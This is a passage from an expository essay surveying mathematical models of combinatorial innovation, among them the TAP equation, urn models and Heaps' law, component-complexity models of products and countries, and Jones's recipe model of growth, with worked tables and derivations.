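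Even if nobody can list future possibilities, a modeller can count combinations of existing things, because ten things form 45 pairs whatever those pairs turn out to do. But to forecast with the equation, the modeller must also assume that the share of useful combinations will stay the same or change in a known way. If people cannot foresee what future combinations will be good for, they have little basis for this assumption.

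The equation is easier to defend as an illustration of how fast possibilities can multiply. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) use it this way in *Biocosmology*, for the range of states open to living things, and say their results are far from firmly established. In *Creative evolution in economics*, Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman (2024) propose a framework for economic theory that allows for possibilities nobody can know or list.

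### What could prevent blow-up

Old technologies may stop being useful as components. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, modelled combination with different forms of ageing. They found that blow-up can occur under some conditions if old inventions remain available, and that ageing can prevent it. If inventors can use only the latest 1,000 inventions, for example, the number of possible combinations stays constant, so inventions arrive at a constant rate and growth is linear. This limits growth much more than the losses in the TAP equation, which remove a fixed percentage of the pool of components but still let it grow.

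Bellina and colleagues suggest that some records can be explained without ageing. US patents have grown exponentially since about 1860, which is well short of blow-up. Each patent carries codes for the technologies it uses, and the number of distinct codes grew roughly linearly until 1980. If patents are combinations of codes, a linear rise in codes can produce an exponential rise in patents. Patents do not become components in this model, so there is no feedback to cause a blow-up. The model describes the pattern well but does not explain why new codes appeared at such a steady rate.

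Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, objects that the equation assumes unlimited resources. In his alternative, innovation uses up a renewable resource, and the number of things is capped. When the resource renews quickly, the number of things still explodes, then levels off. When it renews more slowly, innovation and the resource rise and fall in turn, and when it renews more slowly still, innovation collapses. Andrecut chose the cap and the renewal rates for illustration, so the model shows what effects scarcity could have but not when those effects would occur.

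### Unlimited effort

The TAP equation contains no researchers, machines or budgets. In Weitzman's model, researchers eventually run out of money for testing, but the TAP equation allows 2¹²⁷ combinations in a step as readily as one. Cortês and colleagues suggest, for future work, a version in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations people can test.

Until then, the closest equivalent to more effort is a higher chance of success per step. Starting from two things, raising this chance from 0.01% to 1% shortens the wait about 90-fold, from 7,800 steps to 85. Raising it another hundredfold, to 100%, shortens the wait only 17-fold, to five steps. At 100%, every combination succeeds immediately, so the remaining delay comes only from the steps themselves.

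The continuous form of the equation has no such floor. As in Tsur and Zemel's version of Weitzman's model, a new thing can enter further combinations the instant it appears, so infinitely many generations of things fit into a finite time. Bellina and colleagues derive a formula in which the time to blow-up is inversely proportional to the rate of success. In the step-by-step form, the stock can become extremely large but is still finite after every step.

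Like Weitzman's model, the TAP equation doesn't specify how long a step takes. If every combination works, two things become about 10³⁸ in four steps. The longest chain of dependencies is then four steps long, and extra effort can save time only by making each step faster.

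## Urn and network models of discovery

Weitzman's model and the TAP equation both begin with a count of combinations. Physicists and mathematicians have built other models of the adjacent possible that leave out combinations and describe only how one discovery makes others available. These models produce a sequence of events, such as the songs a person plays, in which some events are new and the rest are repeats, and researchers can compare the sequence directly with real records. Growth is much slower in these models than in the TAP equation.

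### Drawing from the urn

The best known of these models is the urn model with triggering, which Tria, Loreto and colleagues introduced in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013). It starts with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a song, a word or an idea. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back with ρ more balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has never been drawn before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls, each of a colour new to the urn, to represent the possibilities that the discovery opens up.

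Suppose the urn starts with one red, one blue and one green ball, with ρ = 2 and ν = 1. The first draw is always new, since no colour has been drawn before. If it is red, we add two more red balls and two balls in new colours, say one yellow and one purple. The table shows one possible run.

| Draw | Colour | Balls in the urn afterwards | Colours not yet drawn | Chance that the next draw is new |
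|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red (new) | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 2 | red | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 3 | yellow (new) | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| 4 | red | 15 | 5 | 33% |

Nobody could have drawn yellow at the start, because it entered the urn only when red came up.

Each discovery uses up one unseen colour and adds ν + 1, a net gain of ν. If ν were zero, the number of unseen colours would stay the same while the urn filled up with copies. The number of distinct colours drawn would then grow logarithmically, with each tenfold increase in draws yielding about the same number of new ones. According to *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017), an earlier urn by Hoppe has the same slow growth because one novelty does not lead to another.

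### Deriving Heaps' law

Let N₀ be the number of balls at the start and D the number of colours that have come up after t draws. The urn then contains N₀ + νD unseen colours and N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt balls in all. The chance that the next draw is new is the first number divided by the second, so on average

dD/dt = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt).

After many draws the initial balls no longer matter. If ρ is larger than ν, repeats come to dominate and D becomes small compared with t, which leaves

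dD/dt ≈ νD/(ρt).

A 1% increase in draws therefore increases the number of colours by ν/ρ per cent, so D grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ). This is *Heaps' law*, under which the number of distinct things grows as a power, usually below one, of the number of events observed. In the example the exponent is ½, so finding twice as many colours takes about four times as many draws. The full equation gives 100 colours after 5,100 draws and 200 after 20,200.

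If ν is larger than ρ, D grows linearly, and in the long run a share (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1) of draws produces a new colour. With ν = 3 and ρ = 2, that share is a quarter. If ν and ρ are equal, D grows in proportion to t/log t, slightly slower than linearly. Growth is never faster than linear, because each draw produces at most one new colour, so blow-up is impossible when time is measured in draws.

### Words, songs and Wikipedia pages

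Tria and colleagues compared the model with four kinds of record. The Heaps exponent was 0.45 for words in Project Gutenberg books, which means that a text must be nearly five times as long to contain twice as many distinct words. The exponent was 0.77 for pages people edited on Wikipedia, 0.78 for tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us, and 0.68 for songs and 0.56 for artists on the music site Last.fm. None of these records tracks inventions, and a novelty in them may be new to only one person, as when someone hears an old song for the first time.

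The match in exponents is weak evidence, since a modeller can choose ν/ρ to fit. One version of the urn gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) notes that this version is equivalent to the two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process, a standard statistical model of sampling species. Rizzo, Lee and Kertész point out in *Adjacent Possible Innovation Dynamics on Local Optima Networks* (2026) that past discoveries do not affect what is possible in that process. Heaps' law can therefore arise whether or not the adjacent possible expands.

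The order of events is more informative. Tria and colleagues grouped songs by artist, and Wikipedia pages by the page that had first linked to them. Events from the same group were much more clustered than in randomly shuffled copies of the data. To reproduce this, they had to add a rule to the urn model that makes balls unrelated to the last draw less likely to come up. The clusters fit the idea that one novelty triggers another, but a listener who plays ten songs by one artist in a week could have played any of them a year earlier. This kind of triggering depends on attention, whereas the computer could not be built until the logic circuit existed.

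### Colours that never combine

Every new colour enters the urn because of a single earlier colour, so the urn's technology tree is a true tree, unlike the real one. Tria and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that recombination happens in a "black box" in their model. In the random TAP model that Steel and colleagues built with Kauffman, by contrast, any set of existing things may yield a new thing. After 1,000 discoveries, an urn with ν = 1 contains about 1,000 unseen colours, while 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs.

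Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues (2023), in *The dynamics of higher-order novelties*, object that urn models neglect new combinations of things people already know. They count a pair as new the first time one item directly follows another. Someone who plays songs A, B, A and C has heard three different songs and three different pairs: AB, BA and AC. The number of different pairs also follows Heaps' law, but with its own exponent.

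Di Bona and colleagues show that in the urn model, the exponent for pairs gradually converges to the exponent for single items. But in data from 807 Last.fm users, about 19,600 books and the titles of papers in about 18,900 journals, pairs generally had clearly higher exponents than single items. Last.fm users who discovered new songs at the same pace could also differ widely in how fast they made new pairs.

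Their alternative builds on the model in *Network Dynamics of Innovation Processes* (Iacopini, Milojević and Latora, 2017), which replaces the urn with a network of concepts. A walker moves between linked concepts, and its first visit to a concept counts as a discovery. Every link starts with a weight of 1 and gains a fixed amount each time the walker crosses it. The walker chooses links with probability proportional to their weights, so it tends to retrace its steps.

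Iacopini and colleagues tested this on abstracts from four sciences between 1991 and 2010. The number of distinct concepts followed Heaps' law, with exponents of 0.82 in astronomy, 0.85 in ecology, 0.87 in mathematics and 0.91 in economics. Matching the astronomy exponent required each crossing to add 330 to a link's weight. An average astronomy concept has 172 links, so a walker arriving there for the first time has about a 66% chance of going straight back. In economics, where each crossing adds only 6 and the average concept has 20 links, the chance is 27%. These fits could not have served as forecasts, because the network came from the same abstracts and included connections that scientists made only near the end of the period.

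In the version by Di Bona and colleagues, the network grows as the walker explores. The first visit to an item adds new items next to it, and the first crossing of a link adds further links among items the walker has already visited. With one choice of settings, the exponent was 0.56 for items and 0.87 for pairs, a gap the urn model cannot sustain. The model can match most of the real sequences closely, but it has two adjustable settings and only two exponents to match.

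This only partly answers the objection. A new link in the model leads to more links, but it never produces a new item that requires both of the items it connects. Combinations count as novelties but do not become components of further combinations, so the model still lacks the feedback that drives recombinant growth.

### More explorers, same pace

Discoveries per year can rise even as discoveries per draw fall, if the number of people drawing grows. Bellina, Di Bona and colleagues (2026) built a model on this distinction in *The gold-rush effect*. They found that the yearly numbers of patents and scientific papers rose roughly exponentially between 1980 and 2020, while an active inventor or author produced about one a year throughout.

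In their model, each event is a draw from an urn with ν = ρ = 1, which stands for one patent or paper. Every novelty attracts b new explorers, as news of gold attracts prospectors. If there were w₀ explorers at the start, there are now

w = w₀ + bD.

If *w* explorers each produce an average of *a* events per year, there are *aw* events per year. A share *q* of these events are new, and each new event brings in *b* more explorers on average. If *q* stays roughly constant, the number of events per year grows exponentially at a rate of *abq*.

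Bellina and colleagues fitted the model to patents from the European Patent Office and to papers in mathematics, physics and astronomy from the OpenAlex database. They counted a patent as a novelty if its set of technology codes had never occurred before, and applied the same rule to the set of keywords in each paper. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the rows above.

| | Patents | Papers |
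|---|---|---|
| Total, 1980–2020 | 1,432,649 | 7,047,964 |
| Distinct first-named inventors or authors | 894,634 | 1,673,411 |
| New explorers per novelty (b) | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Events per explorer per year (a) | 0.0545 | 0.175 |
| Explorers at the start (w₀) | 269,781 | 295,939 |
| Share of events that are new (q) | 47% | 27% |
| Growth rate (abq) | 3.4% a year | 4.2% a year |

The value of a is far below one because explorers in the model never retire, so a is an average over everyone who has ever taken part. Bellina and colleagues also give a simpler formula in which every event is new and the growth rate is ab. This rate would be about 7% a year for patents and 16% for papers, which is much too fast. The fitted equations give about 15,000 patents in 1980 and 63,000 in 2020, an average growth of 3.7% a year. Their simulations use the full urn rule and follow the records closely.

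The data support the first part of the explanation, that totals rose because more people took part. They provide much less evidence about why those people joined. Explorers and novelties rose in proportion, as the model assumes, but they would also have done so if governments and firms had hired more researchers for other reasons and each had produced novelties at the usual rate. To show that novelties attracted people, a study would need to find that people enter a field after novelties appear in it, and enter faster where there are more of them.

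Bellina and colleagues also consider other rules for entry. If the number of explorers rises only with the logarithm of the number of novelties, growth in calendar time is barely faster than growth per draw. If each novelty raises the number of explorers by a fixed percentage, the model reaches blow-up. But this last rule conflicts with their definition of an explorer as someone who has already produced something. Under that definition, new explorers cannot outnumber events, so yearly output is at most proportional to all the output so far, and growth is at most exponential.

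### Innovation against obsolescence

Unlike the models above, the one in *Idea engines* (Lee, Kempes and West, 2024) lets possibilities disappear. Firms, species or scientists push an innovation front into the adjacent possible, while an obsolescence front follows and removes old possibilities. The space between the fronts can grow forever, shrink to nothing or keep a steady size. Lee and colleagues compared the model with data on firm productivity, COVID variants and scientific citations. They looked at how many firms, variants or papers lie near the innovation front and how many lag behind, which does not test how fast that front moves.

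Lee and Ortega-Díaz (2025), in *Innovation-exnovation dynamics on trees and trusses*, asked how the shape of the space affects the race. Their space has several parallel branches. At one extreme it is a tree, in which each branch advances on its own, as species do. At the other it is a truss, in which any technology in one generation can lead to every technology in the next. Links between branches speed up discovery because a branch that has fallen behind can jump ahead when a neighbouring branch leads into it.

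Obsolescence also spreads along these links. In one of their examples with 50 branches, the obsolescence front removes one generation from an isolated branch every 25 units of time, but two generations per unit of time in a full truss. The innovation front can speed up by the same factor only if enough firms keep up with it, and it tends to leave them behind when it accelerates, whereas the obsolescence front advances without anyone pushing it. More connections therefore raise both the speed of innovation and the risk that the whole system collapses. In Complexity Science Hub's *A 'Speed Limit' for Innovation* (2025), Lee compares this to building a house of cards too quickly.

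The risk of collapse depends heavily on the assumption that obsolescence spreads along the same links as discovery. Transistors made the triode obsolete as a switch, but computers, which had grown out of the triode, survived because engineers could build the same logic circuits from transistors. The speed of the truss depends on another assumption, that a technology becomes available as soon as any one of its predecessors exists. If it needed all of them, extra links would slow discovery. Lee and Ortega-Díaz found healthy, stable growth in only a small range of settings, but did not estimate the settings for any real economy.

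### Getting stuck on good designs

Rizzo and colleagues argue that discovery can also slow down because good designs are hard to leave. They generated artificial landscapes on a grid of a million points. Each point is a possible design, and its height is how well the design performs. A *local optimum* is a design that no small change can improve, like the top of a hill. Its basin is the set of all designs from which a series of small improvements leads to it.

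They then turned each landscape into a network of its local optima. From each optimum they made 200 random jumps to nearby points and climbed uphill from there. If 60 of these climbs ended at one other optimum, the link to it got a probability of 30%. A simulated inventor then moved from optimum to optimum with these probabilities. The highest optima tend to have large basins, which makes them easy to reach and difficult to escape.

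Discoveries came in bursts. The inventor would enter a new region, quickly find many optima and then spend a long time revisiting them. Averaged over 1,000 walks of 200,000 steps, the number of optima found followed Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.763, so doubling the number took about two and a half times as many steps. On smoother landscapes, with fewer and broader basins, the exponent fell to 0.650. When the inventor also had a one-in-100,000 chance at each step of jumping to a random optimum, the exponent rose slightly, to 0.777.

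This model has no reinforcement rule and adds no new possibilities, yet it produces Heaps' law with an exponent in the usual range. This is further reason not to treat the law as evidence for any particular mechanism. The power law must eventually end because the landscape is finite. The network that Rizzo and colleagues describe in most detail has 47,272 optima.

### Unlimited explorers

Enough explorers could draw every unseen colour in the urn at once. This extends the model by Tria and colleagues, who consider one draw at a time. The example urn would yield three colours in the first round, six in the second and twelve in the third. After 20 rounds the explorers would have found about 3.1 million colours. One person drawing at random would need about five trillion draws to find as many. The number of new colours doubles each round, so growth is exponential and never explosive, unlike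 in Weitzman's model with free testing. Adding more explorers cannot reduce the 20 rounds, because a colour from the last round depends on a chain of 19 earlier ones.

The gold-rush model, like the continuous form of the TAP equation, has no such floor. A one-off increase in the number of explorers still has a limited effect on growth. With the fitted values for patents, if there were ten times as many explorers, output would reach any given level about 68 years earlier but would then grow at the same 3.4% a year. Raising what each explorer produces would raise the growth rate itself.

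In the network models, the wait depends on how many steps apart the items are, and real networks of concepts are very compact. The astronomy network has 103,069 concepts, but on average only 2.48 links separate one from another. Walkers spreading out from a single concept along every link at once would reach most of the field within a few steps. Searching the landscapes of Rizzo and colleagues can take even fewer successive steps. They found all the local optima by climbing uphill from every point on the grid, and a large enough research effort could make all those climbs at the same time, but only if people could try a distant design without first mastering the ones in between.

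These short distances probably make real technology look too easy to explore. The network links two concepts if they appear in the same abstract, even if neither depends on the other. A walker can also reach a concept from any one of its neighbours, so it could reach GPS from the atomic clock alone, whereas engineers also needed satellites.

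## Products that need several components at once

An engineer who has atomic clocks and receivers but no satellites cannot make GPS. Some models apply this all-or-nothing rule to every product. They start from a fixed list of products and the components each one needs, and people can make a product as soon as they have all of its components. In these models, nobody wastes effort on combinations that fail, and products do not become components of other products. The models describe how the number of products people can make grows as they acquire more components.

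### Holding part of the set

Suppose there are 20 possible components and a product needs three specific ones. The 20 components form 1,140 sets of three. Someone who holds five components, picked at random, holds ten of those sets, so the chance of being able to make the product is 10 in 1,140, or about 1%. In general, someone who holds n of the 20 components can make a product that needs c of them with probability C(n, c)/C(20, c), where C(n, c) is the number of sets of c components among n.

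| Components held | Product needing 3 | Product needing 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.04% |
| 15 | 40% | 5% |
| 19 | 85% | 60% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

Products that need many components become possible late and suddenly. Going from ten components to 15, out of a total of 20, raises the chance of being able to make a three-component product about fourfold, and an eight-component product 143-fold. Someone who lacks only one of the 20 still has a 40% chance of being unable to make the eight-component product.

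### A conservation law

Fink and Reeves (2019), in *How much can we influence the rate of innovation?*, extend this calculation to whole lists of products. They call the number of distinct components in a product its complexity, so "banana", with three different letters, has a complexity of three. If N possible components make P products of complexity c, someone with a random n of them can make on average

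P × C(n, c)/C(N, c)

of those products. Dividing this average by C(n, c) leaves P/C(N, c), which is the same however many components the person holds. Fink and Reeves call this a conservation law. It is exact, and it holds even if some components nearly always occur together.

Under this law, when there are far more components than any one product needs, multiplying the number of components by x multiplies the number of products that need c components by about x^c. Doubling the components gives about eight times as many products that need three components and about 256 times as many that need eight. To forecast the total number of products, a forecaster can group today's products by how many components they need, multiply each group by its factor and add the results.

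Fink and Reeves tried this on about 39,900 English words, 56,498 recipes, 3,053 cocktails and 1,158 software products, the last made with 993 development tools. They took the first two-thirds of the components in alphabetical order and forecast how many products the full set would make. The letters *a* to *q* make 2,800 words, and from these they forecast 29,809 words for the whole alphabet. They report an error of 2.8%, but this is the error in the logarithm of the number of words, and the forecast itself is about 25% too low. Converted in the same way, the errors are roughly 30% for recipes, 11% for cocktails and 3% for software. The forecast for words is still quite accurate, given that their number grew 14-fold. The law is a theorem, so these tests could not have refuted it, but they show that a single selection of components can be close enough to the average for the law to be useful.

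### Impatient and patient strategies

The best component to acquire depends on how many others a person already has, because complex products multiply faster than simple ones as components are added. In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2017), Fink, Reeves and colleagues define a component's usefulness as the number of products a person can make with it but not without it. In a kitchen with all 381 ingredients, cayenne is more useful than cocoa (7,950 recipes against 4,801), but with only the first 127 ingredients in alphabetical order, cocoa is more useful (89 against 43).

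The ranking changes because recipes with cayenne have 10.6 ingredients on average, while those with cocoa have 7.2. A cook with a third of the ingredients can make about a third of the one-ingredient recipes, a ninth of the two-ingredient recipes and so on, so missing ingredients rule out a larger share of the cayenne recipes.

Fink and colleagues show that a cook in the small kitchen could have foreseen the change. Scaling up the small kitchen's recipes forecasts 3,569 for cayenne and 1,485 for cocoa in the full kitchen. The order is right, but both numbers are less than half the true ones. The cayenne forecast also depends heavily on a single eight-ingredient recipe, which the formula counts 3⁷, or 2,187, times. Without that recipe, the forecast for cayenne would have been 1,382, and cocoa would have stayed ahead.

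An impatient strategy acquires the component that is most useful now, while a patient strategy acquires the one that will be most useful later, when many more components have been acquired. Fink and colleagues compared the two on words, recipes and software, and both did better than acquiring components in alphabetical order. For words, the two strategies were almost identical because the most useful letters in a small set are also the most useful in a large one. In cooking, the impatient strategy produced twice as many recipes as the patient one at first, but half as many later. In software, the impatient strategy had about a tenfold lead early on before the patient one overtook it.

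The gap between the strategies was widest where some components belonged to much more complex products than others did. A young firm that needs something to sell soon may have to be impatient even if patience would eventually give it more products.

### What people can influence

Fink and Reeves conclude that people can influence the rate of innovation through their choice of components. For example, if letters are components and words are products, the letters *a* to *e* make 28 words. Adding *f* raises the total to 46, while adding *l* instead raises it to 82. In this model, people cannot influence the average rate over all possible orders of acquisition, which depends only on how many products there are of each complexity.

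To show how much variation in recipe length matters, Fink and Reeves joined all the recipes into one strip of 464,405 ingredients and cut it into 55,000 imaginary recipes in three different ways. The recipes averaged eight ingredients each time, but their lengths varied by different amounts. The formulas imply that a cook with a quarter of the ingredients could make only about one recipe if every recipe had exactly eight ingredients. The cook could make about 30 if the lengths followed a binomial distribution, which varies moderately, and about 140 if they followed a Poisson distribution, which varies more and includes more short recipes. A cook with every ingredient could make all 55,000 in each case. Simulations in which cooks acquired ingredients in random order matched the predicted curves.

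However, product complexity is fixed only as long as the list of products is fixed, and designers can often make a product with fewer components. In the example with 20 components, someone who has ten is about four times as likely to be able to make a design that needs seven components as one that needs eight, but someone who has 15 is only 1.6 times as likely. Fink and Reeves similarly point out that cheap, simplified products help poor communities more than rich ones.

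People can also reduce complexity by turning a combination into a single component. Fink and Teimouri did this 20 times for words, recipes and drug therapies, each time choosing the pair that helped most. The number of products that a person could make from a random selection of components grew by a factor of between 2 and 28. People can therefore also have some influence over the part of the innovation rate that Fink and Reeves treat as predetermined.

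They also measure the rate per component acquired, not per year. They begin by observing that computing speed has risen by about 40% a year while the price of coal has stayed roughly constant, but their tests count makeable products, not improvements in speed or cost. Whether differences in complexity explain such contrasts is still an open question.

### Why poor countries may stay poor

*The Network Structure of Economic Output* (Hausmann and Hidalgo, 2011) applies the all-or-nothing rule to countries. The components are *capabilities*, inputs that a producer must find locally because they are hard to import, such as skilled leather tanners, port services or suitable regulations.

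Countries that export many products also tend to export rarer ones, which makes sense if rare products need more capabilities. Cameroon, Chile and the Netherlands each had about 15 million people in 2000, but out of 772 kinds of product, Cameroon exported 91, Chile 487 and the Netherlands 745. Each product Cameroon exported was also exported by 87 other countries on average, compared with only 41 for the Netherlands.

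In the model there are N capabilities, and each product needs any given one with probability q. A country has k of them. A particular capability is no obstacle to making a product if the product does not need it, which has probability 1 − q, or if the product needs it and the country has it, which has probability qk/N. The country can make the product only if none of the N capabilities is an obstacle, so the share of all products it can make is

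(1 − q + qk/N)^N.

Hausmann and Hidalgo found that the model fits the trade data best with 65 to 80 capabilities, of which the average country has between 80% and 90%. The table is a new calculation from their formula, using one of their fits (80 capabilities, a q of 0.18 and 772 products).

| Capabilities a country has | Products it can make | Products gained from one more capability |
|---|---|---|
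| 20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 20 | 4 |
| 70 | 126 | 25 |
| 79 | 645 | 127 |

A country with 40 capabilities would have to add about ten random ones, on average, to gain two or three products, so it has little reason to add any. Hausmann and Hidalgo call this the quiescence trap. They argue that a government can't easily escape it by providing one missing capability, because the poorest countries usually lack many others too.

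One more capability raises the number of products by 20% to 23% in every row, so there is no trap in percentage terms. *Variety, Complexity and Economic Development* (van Dam and Frenken, 2019) studies a simpler model in which this percentage is exactly constant. A poor country still gains almost no products from one more capability, because it makes almost none to begin with.

The trap also depends on a shortage of simple products. With the values in the table, products need about 14 capabilities on average, and fewer than two of the 772 need five or fewer. If there were many simple products, as in the Poisson version of the recipe experiment, countries with few capabilities would have more to gain. They would also gain more if they chose capabilities for a particular product instead of at random, and a firm that lacks only a port has a strong reason to press for one.

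The evidence for the trap is indirect, because Hausmann and Hidalgo infer capabilities from exports rather than observing them. Their basic model also predicts that countries differ much less in their number of exports than they do in the data. They get a better match by giving each country its own probability of having a capability, but this adds a parameter for every country.

Countries with more capabilities do not always make more kinds of products. Van Dam and Frenken point out that countries tend to make a wider variety of products as they become richer, but that the variety falls at the highest incomes. They reproduce this pattern by assuming that countries with many capabilities stop making the simplest products, which they can import more cheaply. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, likewise predict that the most capable economies specialise in complex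 products and are less diverse than those slightly below them.

A newer model makes the trap depend on how demanding products are. In *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025), Hidalgo and Stojkoski assume that economies build capabilities by investing part of their output. In the simplest version there is one capability, of which an economy has a level r between 0 and 1, and products need it with an average intensity q. The level then rises at a rate proportional to

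(1 − r)(1 − q + qr).

If q is below one half, economies that start with none of the capability build it fastest and catch up. If q is 0.8, growth is fastest at a capability level of 0.375, and an economy at zero builds the capability at 64% of that speed. It can grow from zero because this version of the model lets economies produce a little without the capability. If they could produce nothing without it, an economy at zero would have nothing to invest and would stay there. Data on international trade and on local industries in the United States and Brazil are broadly consistent with the model, since complex activities tend to grow faster in more complex economies.

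### Seeking all the components at once

With unlimited research effort, 20 teams could each look for one of the 20 components in the first example. If no component depended on another, they could find all of them in one round and make every product in the next, whether it needed three components or eight. Complex products take a long time in the model only because people acquire components one at a time. A country that could build all 80 capabilities at once would also escape the quiescence trap, because it would not matter that the first few were useless on their own.

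Teams cannot find all of a product's components at the same time if some of them are products made from other components. GPS needs atomic clocks, which engineers have to make from lasers, microwave cavities and vacuum chambers. The recipe data list butter as an ingredient but do not record that it must first be made from cream. The serial constraint depends on which components need which others, and the lists omit this.

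If the 20 components formed a single chain, finding them would take 20 rounds and they could be acquired in only one order, so an average over all orders would no longer measure how fast products become possible to make. The list of products would still be the same as if the components were independent, and the conservation law would give the same numbers.

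## How much the best combination improves

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that the light bulb mattered mainly because it was a better source of light than the candle. A count of technologies leaves this out, because it adds the bulb as just one more source of light. Some models therefore give every combination a value and assume that people use only the best one they have found for each purpose. Progress then depends on how often a new combination beats the best so far, and by how much.

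Jones treats the productivity of each combination as an independent random draw from a fixed probability distribution, so finding one good combination doesn't change the odds that the next will be good. (In the original paper, components are "ingredients" and combinations are "recipes".)

### The chance of a new record

Let K be the number of combinations that people have tested for some product, and Z the productivity of the best of them. Let F̄(x) be the chance that a random combination has a productivity of at least x. The chance that the next combination beats the best so far is then F̄(Z). Jones proves that as K grows, the quantity

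K × F̄(Z)

settles down to a random variable with an exponential distribution and a mean of one. In words, the number of draws times the chance of beating the current best stops trending up or down, although luck makes it higher in some cases than in others.

The proof is short. K × F̄(Z) is at least m only if none of the K draws landed in the top m/K of the distribution. Each draw misses that region with probability 1 − m/K, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. After 1,000 draws, for example, there is a 37% chance that none has landed in the top thousandth. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones calls the random variable a measure of "luck relative to trend". A value above one means that the best combination is worse than expected from that many draws.

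After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K. In a stable climate, for example, each of 1,001 days is equally likely to be the hottest, so the last day has a 1 in 1,001 chance of setting the record, whatever the distribution of temperatures. The expected number of records in K draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is about 14 for a million draws and only about 28 for a trillion.

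### Fat tails and thin tails

The shape of the distribution determines how large each record is. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, wanted to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. The explanation uses a Pareto distribution, in which F̄(x) = x^(−β). This distribution has a fat tail, meaning that very high values are rare but not extremely rare. Setting K × F̄(Z) equal to its mean of one gives

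Z ≈ K^(1/β).

If the number of draws grows exponentially at rate g_K, productivity grows exponentially at rate g_K/β. On average, a new record beats the old best by a fixed percentage. With β = 5, that percentage is 25%, whether the old best was 10 or 1,000.

An exponential distribution, in which F̄(x) = e^(−θx), has a thin tail. The same step now gives

Z ≈ log K/θ,

where log is the natural logarithm. Each record adds 1/θ on average, however high the old best was. With θ = 1, the best of a million combinations has an expected productivity of about 14, and the best of a trillion about 28. Doubling productivity therefore means squaring the number of combinations. If K grows exponentially, log K rises by the same amount each year, so productivity rises in a straight line and its percentage growth fades towards zero.

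A normal distribution has an even thinner tail. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives the odds of a new record when the mean is zero and the standard deviation is one. A new combination has a 1 in 2 chance of beating a best productivity of 0, about a 1 in 6 chance of beating 1, and less than a 1 in 3 million chance of beating 5. Under a Pareto distribution with β = 2, raising the best productivity from 1 to 5 makes a record only 25 times as rare.

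The same condition matters in models without combinations. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), growth comes from replicating highly skilled experts. That growth can last if the distribution of skill has a fat upper tail, but fades if the tail is thin.

### When each component doubles the number of draws

Jones found another way to get lasting growth, which is to draw from a thin tail much faster. With N components, there are K = 2^N combinations of all sizes. Then log K equals N log 2, and for the exponential distribution

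Z ≈ N log 2/θ.

Productivity is now proportional to the number of components, so it grows at the same rate, g_N. Twenty components form about a million combinations and forty form about a trillion. Doubling the number of components therefore squares the number of draws, which is the increase needed to double productivity.

For a Weibull distribution, in which F̄(x) = e^(−x^β), Z grows like (log K)^(1/β), and productivity grows at rate g_N/β. A higher β means a thinner tail and slower growth. The upper tail of a normal distribution behaves like a Weibull tail with β = 2, so productivity grows half as fast as the number of components, and doubling productivity requires four times as many components.

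| Distribution | Best of K draws grows like | If K grows exponentially | If K = 2^N and N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | steady growth at g_K/β | explosive growth |
| Lognormal | exp(√(2 log K)) | growth fades slowly | ever faster growth |
| Exponential | log K | growth fades | steady growth at g_N |
| Normal | √(log K) | growth fades | steady growth at g_N/2 |
| Gompertz | log(log K) | growth fades | growth fades |

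The lognormal and Gompertz rows show that a thin tail is not enough for steady growth. If the logarithm of productivity follows a normal distribution, growth accelerates forever. If productivity follows a Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, the tail is so thin that productivity grows only linearly, even with 2^N draws. Jones proves that steady growth requires the logarithm of F̄(x) to fall like a power of x. Many familiar distributions, including the gamma and logistic, meet this condition, so it is less restrictive than it sounds. It is still an assumption about technologies that nobody has invented yet, and replacing a normal distribution with a lognormal one turns steady growth into explosive growth.

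### From researchers to growth

In Jones's full model, the economy makes a very large number of products, each with the best combination found for it so far. Good and bad luck cancel out across products. Population grows at a constant rate, g_L, and a fixed share of people work as researchers, R. They evaluate new components at the rate

dN/dt = αR^λ N^φ.

The constant α measures how productive researchers are. If λ is below one, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate. Past discoveries make new components easier to evaluate if φ is positive and harder if it is negative.

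Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate of N, which is αR^λ/N^(1−φ). It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which requires λg_L = (1 − φ)g_N. With Weibull draws, output per person therefore grows in the long run at

g = λg_L/(β(1 − φ)).

If population grows by 1% a year, λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, the number of components grows by 2% a year. Output per person then grows by 2% a year if productivity follows an exponential distribution, and by 1% if it follows a normal one. If population and the number of researchers stopped growing, researchers would still find improvements, but the growth rate would gradually fall to zero.

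In Weitzman's model, growth becomes steady only once the number of possible combinations no longer limits it. In Jones's model that number always matters, because the distribution of combinations has a thin tail. Exceptional combinations are so rare that growth would slow if the number of possible combinations did not grow explosively.

### A constant or a rising flow of good ideas

Fat and thin tails can produce the same productivity growth with different numbers of improvements. After K combinations have been tried, a new one has about a 1/K chance of setting a record, so the number of records per product per year equals the growth rate of K. In Kortum's model this rate is constant. In Jones's model, each new component doubles K and adds about 0.69 records per product, so when λ is 1 and φ is 0, the number of records per product per year is proportional to the number of researchers.

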